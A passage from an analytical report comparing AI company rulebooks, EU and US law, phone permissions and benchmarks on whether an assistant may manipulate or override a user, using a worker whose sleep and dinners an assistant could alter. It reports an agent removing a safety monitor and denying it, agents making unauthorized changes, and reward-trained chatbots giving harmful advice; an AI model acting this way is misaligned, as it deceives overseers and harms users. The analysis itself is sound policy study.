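- developer: instructions from the company that builds the product
- user: instructions from the person, and defaults that she or the developer can override explicitly
- guideline: defaults that context alone can override

Control of side effects used to be a root rule and is now a user-level default. Mowshowitz regrets the change, though he reports Claude Opus's assessment that it made no practical difference because of what users could already permit. The change may matter to someone in a hurry. If the woman says "Do whatever it takes, and don't bother me with the details", the assistant could read this as an explicit waiver of the default, even though she was probably thinking of late nights and not of her friends.

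Under another new rule, the model must not evade a restriction by delegating or acting indirectly. So an assistant that may not touch her calendar can't ask a second agent to decline the dinner. The model should also treat side effects as real even if it suspects it is in a test, unless someone has explicitly told it otherwise.

Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to ask when a request is truly ambiguous, but they count unnecessary questions during simple tasks as a fault. They also want it to refuse actions that could cause "severe or irreversible harm", even at the user's request. The literal wording covers a missed dinner, which can't be undone, but few people would apply it that way, so Claude has to judge how much a lost evening matters.

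The ranking of instructions creates a separate problem when someone other than the user supplies the assistant. Suppose the woman's employer built it and instructs it to keep staff working until their reports are done. Under OpenAI's ranking, the employer is the developer, so its instructions outrank hers and it can switch off a user-level default. Root rules and the red lines still apply, and her protection then depends largely on whether the assistant's messages count as manipulation. Anthropic similarly lets companies restrict what Claude does for their users, but not turn it against those users' basic interests. Under either document, an employer could probably defend hourly reminders but would have much more trouble defending messages designed to frighten her.

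The table applies the two documents to the five levers, assuming the woman uses the assistant on her own account. The entries are interpretations of general principles.

| Lever | Claude's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec |
|---|---|---|
| Formatting and references | permitted | permitted |
| Earlier bedtime | may suggest it; dimming the lights without telling her is doubtful | may suggest it; should control the effects of the lights and tell her about them |
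| Less sleep, timed caffeine | may help if she wants this, after raising concerns | may help if she wants this, after warning her |
| Declined engagements | only with her agreement | only with her agreement, unless she has waived the default |
| Anxious messages | not permitted if they exaggerate | not permitted if they manipulate her |

The rules cover messages most clearly. For schedules and surroundings, an assistant has to work from broad ideas such as autonomy, side effects and well-being. The rules are least clear about cases like dimming the bedroom lights. This involves no false statement, and the person can turn the lights up again, so an assistant could treat it as just good service and fail to mention it.

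Both companies also forbid the assistant to impose a healthier life on her. If she wants to work until three in the morning, it may object, but it should respect her decision. This will sometimes allow her to harm herself, but the alternative is an assistant that overrides adults' decisions about their own lives.

An AI health coach might not follow these rules at all. Askell and Carlsmith wrote the constitution for general-access Claude models, and they note that some specialized models don't fully fit it. An assistant that adjusts sleep or medication schedules may well be a specialized model, so its users would have reason to ask which rules it follows.

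### The European ban on manipulation

Companies can rewrite their own rules, but in the European Union Article 5 of the AI Act has applied since February 2025. Its ban on manipulation has four elements, and a system breaks it only if all four are present:

- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- These aim to distort a person's behaviour materially, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing her ability to make an informed decision.
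- She takes a decision that she would not otherwise have taken.
- This causes significant harm to her or to someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

A second ban covers systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. Like the first, it requires significant harm. The maximum fine for violating either ban is 35 million euros or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

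Each method in the report example tends to lack one of the elements. Cutting the woman's sleep could cause serious harm if she drives to work, but it isn't manipulation if the assistant suggests it openly and explains the risk. Declining her dinners may damage her friendships, but the assistant makes that decision, so nothing has distorted her judgment. The anxious messages come closest to meeting all the elements because they impair her judgment and keep her at her desk, but a court might not regard one bad week as significant harm.

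A longer campaign would be riskier for the developer, because the Act's preamble says that harm can accumulate. It also says that the harm need not be intended, which matters for systems that learn, since their developers may never have planned any manipulation. The European Commission's *Guidelines on Prohibited Artificial Intelligence Practices* (2025) include systems that learned to manipulate because their training on human feedback could be gamed. Williams and colleagues produced something very close to this when they trained a chatbot on simulated users' approval.

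The Commission's guidelines, which do not bind courts, give the example of a well-being chatbot meant to encourage a healthy lifestyle. The ban applies if the chatbot exploits users' weaknesses and pushes them into excessive exercise without rest or water, and some users can reasonably be expected to follow the advice and suffer serious harm.

In another example, a therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to steer people towards healthier habits, such as giving up smoking. The Commission considers this outside the ban because the discomfort is temporary and the health benefit outweighs it. The law therefore allows some secret influence if it is good for the person, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI both ask for more openness. The same chatbot would fail many of the philosophical tests of approval because it influences people without their knowledge.

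The guidelines also allow a system to persuade people by appealing to their reasons and even their emotions, provided it is transparent and respects their autonomy. The preamble separately protects medical treatment that follows the law and medical standards, including rules on consent, so Article 5 should not prohibit sleep restriction therapy.

Akbulut and colleagues argue that developers should look for manipulation before it causes significant harm. Before a model's release, developers can observe its behaviour much more reliably than its eventual effects on people. Small harms to individuals may also add up to a large harm across a society. An assistant that shortens ten million users' sleep by twenty minutes a night might not significantly harm any one of them in the legal sense, but together they would lose more than three million hours each night.

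### Wellness and therapy in the United States

American regulators sort health software largely by what its maker claims it does. Under its general wellness policy, revised in January 2026, the Food and Drug Administration does not regulate low-risk products as medical devices if they only promote a healthy lifestyle. The policy includes sleep management as an example of a wellness purpose, but it does not cover software marketed as a treatment for insomnia.

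Two apps could therefore set the same bedtime but fall under different legal rules, because one promises "better sleep habits" and the other treats a disorder. This distinction makes some sense for ordinary advice, but it works less well for an optimizer that can restrict someone's sleep as a means to another goal. The maker of the woman's assistant claims only that it helps with reports, although it may affect her sleep more than many health apps would.

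Some states regulate chatbots more strictly. Illinois passed a law in August 2025 that forbids AI systems to provide therapy or make therapeutic decisions. Licensed professionals may still use AI for administrative work and some other support. The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for a violation. California's law on companion chatbots, which took effect in January 2026, requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must by default remind the user at least every three hours to take a break.

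California law requires companion chatbots to give break reminders, which work by changing the user's behavior. The law's definition of a companion chatbot excludes software that a business uses only for productivity, so an assistant for writing reports may not be covered. But an assistant that helps someone write all evening and makes her too worried to stop can affect her mood as much as a companion can.

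In 2017 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional body that writes technical standards, began a project called P7008 on ethically driven nudging by autonomous systems. Its definition of nudging covers overt and hidden suggestions that influence a user's behaviour or emotions, which is wide enough to include adjusting the bedroom lights as well as sending messages. The P marks a draft, and even finished standards of this kind are usually voluntary. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that most efforts to manage AI risks remain voluntary, though a few jurisdictions are turning some practices into legal requirements.

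### What a permission covers

An assistant also needs technical access for most of the ways it could influence a person. An iPhone app that wants to use the calendar can request full access or permission only to add events. The user also chooses whether the app may send notifications. Each permission lets one app use one part of the phone, without specifying what the app may use it for.

An assistant with full access to a calendar can look for a free hour, move a meeting or delete a dinner, but the woman may have granted access only so that it could look for a free hour. She also can't allow reminders while blocking attempts to frighten her, because the phone handles both as notifications. The sleep agent that Rezaee and Boccagno built was instructed to send only reminders, and no more than three a day, but Rezaee had to write those limits himself.

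Some agents ask for consent to individual actions. OpenAI trained its ChatGPT agent, launched in July 2025, to ask before doing things with real-world consequences, such as making a purchase. It also required the user to watch while the agent did certain sensitive tasks, such as sending email. These checks protect people much better than a single permission for a whole account.

But a person asked to approve a single action can miss the alternatives and what the assistant plans to do next. If the assistant asks "Decline dinner on Thursday?", the woman learns what will happen to her calendar, but not that the assistant could have formatted the references instead, or that it plans to ask about Friday's dinner next. She might approve each request and lose a week of company that she would have refused to give up all at once. If the assistant asked for consent by kind of lever, she could decide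 in advance that it may change her meetings but not her plans with friends, and she would answer one question instead of seven.

### Whether models follow the rules

*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) tested how well OpenAI's models follow the Model Spec, using 596 short conversations that covered 225 specific points. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, scored each reply five times on a scale of 1 to 7, and a reply passed if its median score was 6 or 7.

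| Model | Replies that complied |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| OpenAI o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

Even the best model failed about 65 of the 596 conversations. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the test gives trivial style rules the same weight as serious rules. It also has fewer than three conversations for each point, all everyday exchanges with no attempts to trick the model. The test came out in March 2026, so it measured compliance with an earlier Spec.

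The test covers only text, which is a more serious gap for the report example. Guo and Wolfe say that OpenAI uses separate internal tests for agentic settings, where a model acts through tools. A model could therefore respect a user's choices in every test conversation and still decline her dinner when it has access to her calendar. *Task Success Is Not Enough* describes agents making unauthorized changes, which suggests that the worry is reasonable. In *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, Constantin (2026) also notes that a week before the new Spec appeared, OpenAI reported that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec.

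Outside researchers have built tests that deal more directly with manipulation. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses 660 prompts to test chatbots for six manipulative design patterns, including flattery and attempts to keep the user talking. On average, the 14 models tested showed these patterns in 48% of cases. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) measures six kinds of support for human agency, such as asking clarifying questions and leaving important decisions to the user. Support was low to moderate overall. Anthropic's models scored highest on average but lowest on avoiding attempts to change the user's values.

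That last result is hard to interpret because Kanwal and Tran's point about schools also applies to assistants: one that never questioned anyone's values would be a poor adviser to someone who asked whether her values made sense. Both benchmarks also tested models that newer ones have since replaced. And as Akbulut and colleagues point out, testing only a model's replies cannot show whether they deceived anyone.

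Anthropic has developed a scale for grading real conversations by how far they could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. It also covers factors that could worsen the effect, such as attachment, dependence and vulnerability. The scale distinguishes someone who asks "should I send this now?" from someone who hands over all her decisions. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) applied it to 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found severe potential for distortion in fewer than one in a thousand. The rate was higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. Users rated conversations with potential for distortion more highly than others.

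One in a thousand is a low rate, but a service with a hundred million conversations a day would have up to a hundred thousand severe cases daily. The figures measure only potential, since the researchers could not see what people did afterwards. The ratings are more worrying because they suggest that real users, like the simulated ones in earlier experiments, may reward an assistant for breaking its own rules.

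### Rules or judgment

Critics complain that such rules are too vague to hold anyone to. In *Claude's AI Constitution Series*, Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues urge Anthropic to tie its undefined ethical terms to human rights law, including the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The rules are indeed vague, since a phrase like "genuine interest" could support sending the woman to bed, keeping her up to save her job, or leaving her alone.

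Human rights law would help less with this than with a government's use of AI. Article 24 of the Universal Declaration recognizes a right to rest and leisure, including reasonable limits on working hours. The woman could use it to make a good argument against her employer, but it doesn't settle whether her assistant may dim the lights at ten.

Mowshowitz thinks many of the new examples in OpenAI's Spec are too easy because several principles support the same answer. A model learns little from them about cases where the principles conflict. For instance, almost any principle would rule out locking the woman in her study. A better example would be an assistant that has noticed she works best when slightly worried and has something true but alarming to tell her.

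Askell and Carlsmith defend judgment by arguing that rules fail in situations their writers did not foresee. A narrow rule can also teach a model the wrong lesson. If developers trained Claude to always recommend professional help when someone discusses their emotions, it might learn that protecting itself matters more than helping the person. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* gives a similar reason for its new approach, which is that models now encounter situations their instructions don't address.

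This is a good argument for letting the assistant judge what to say. A rule against mentioning missed deadlines would stop the assistant from telling the woman something she needs to know, and no list of forbidden words could separate a helpful warning from a cruel one.

It is a weaker defence of letting the assistant judge what to do with her calendar or lights. Askell and Carlsmith accept that firm rules make sense where mistakes are serious, where a model's judgment may not be reliable enough, or where a lack of firm commitments would encourage manipulation. The second condition applies when the assistant's reward depends on the person it is changing. The models Williams and colleagues studied gave harmful advice and explained it as concern for the user, so their judgment failed in the cases where it was needed.

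Firm rules about actions are also much easier to check than firm rules about words. The woman can read a log on Saturday and see whether the assistant declined a dinner without asking her. Someone judging whether a message was more frightening than the facts warranted has to know the facts, the woman and what else the assistant could have written.
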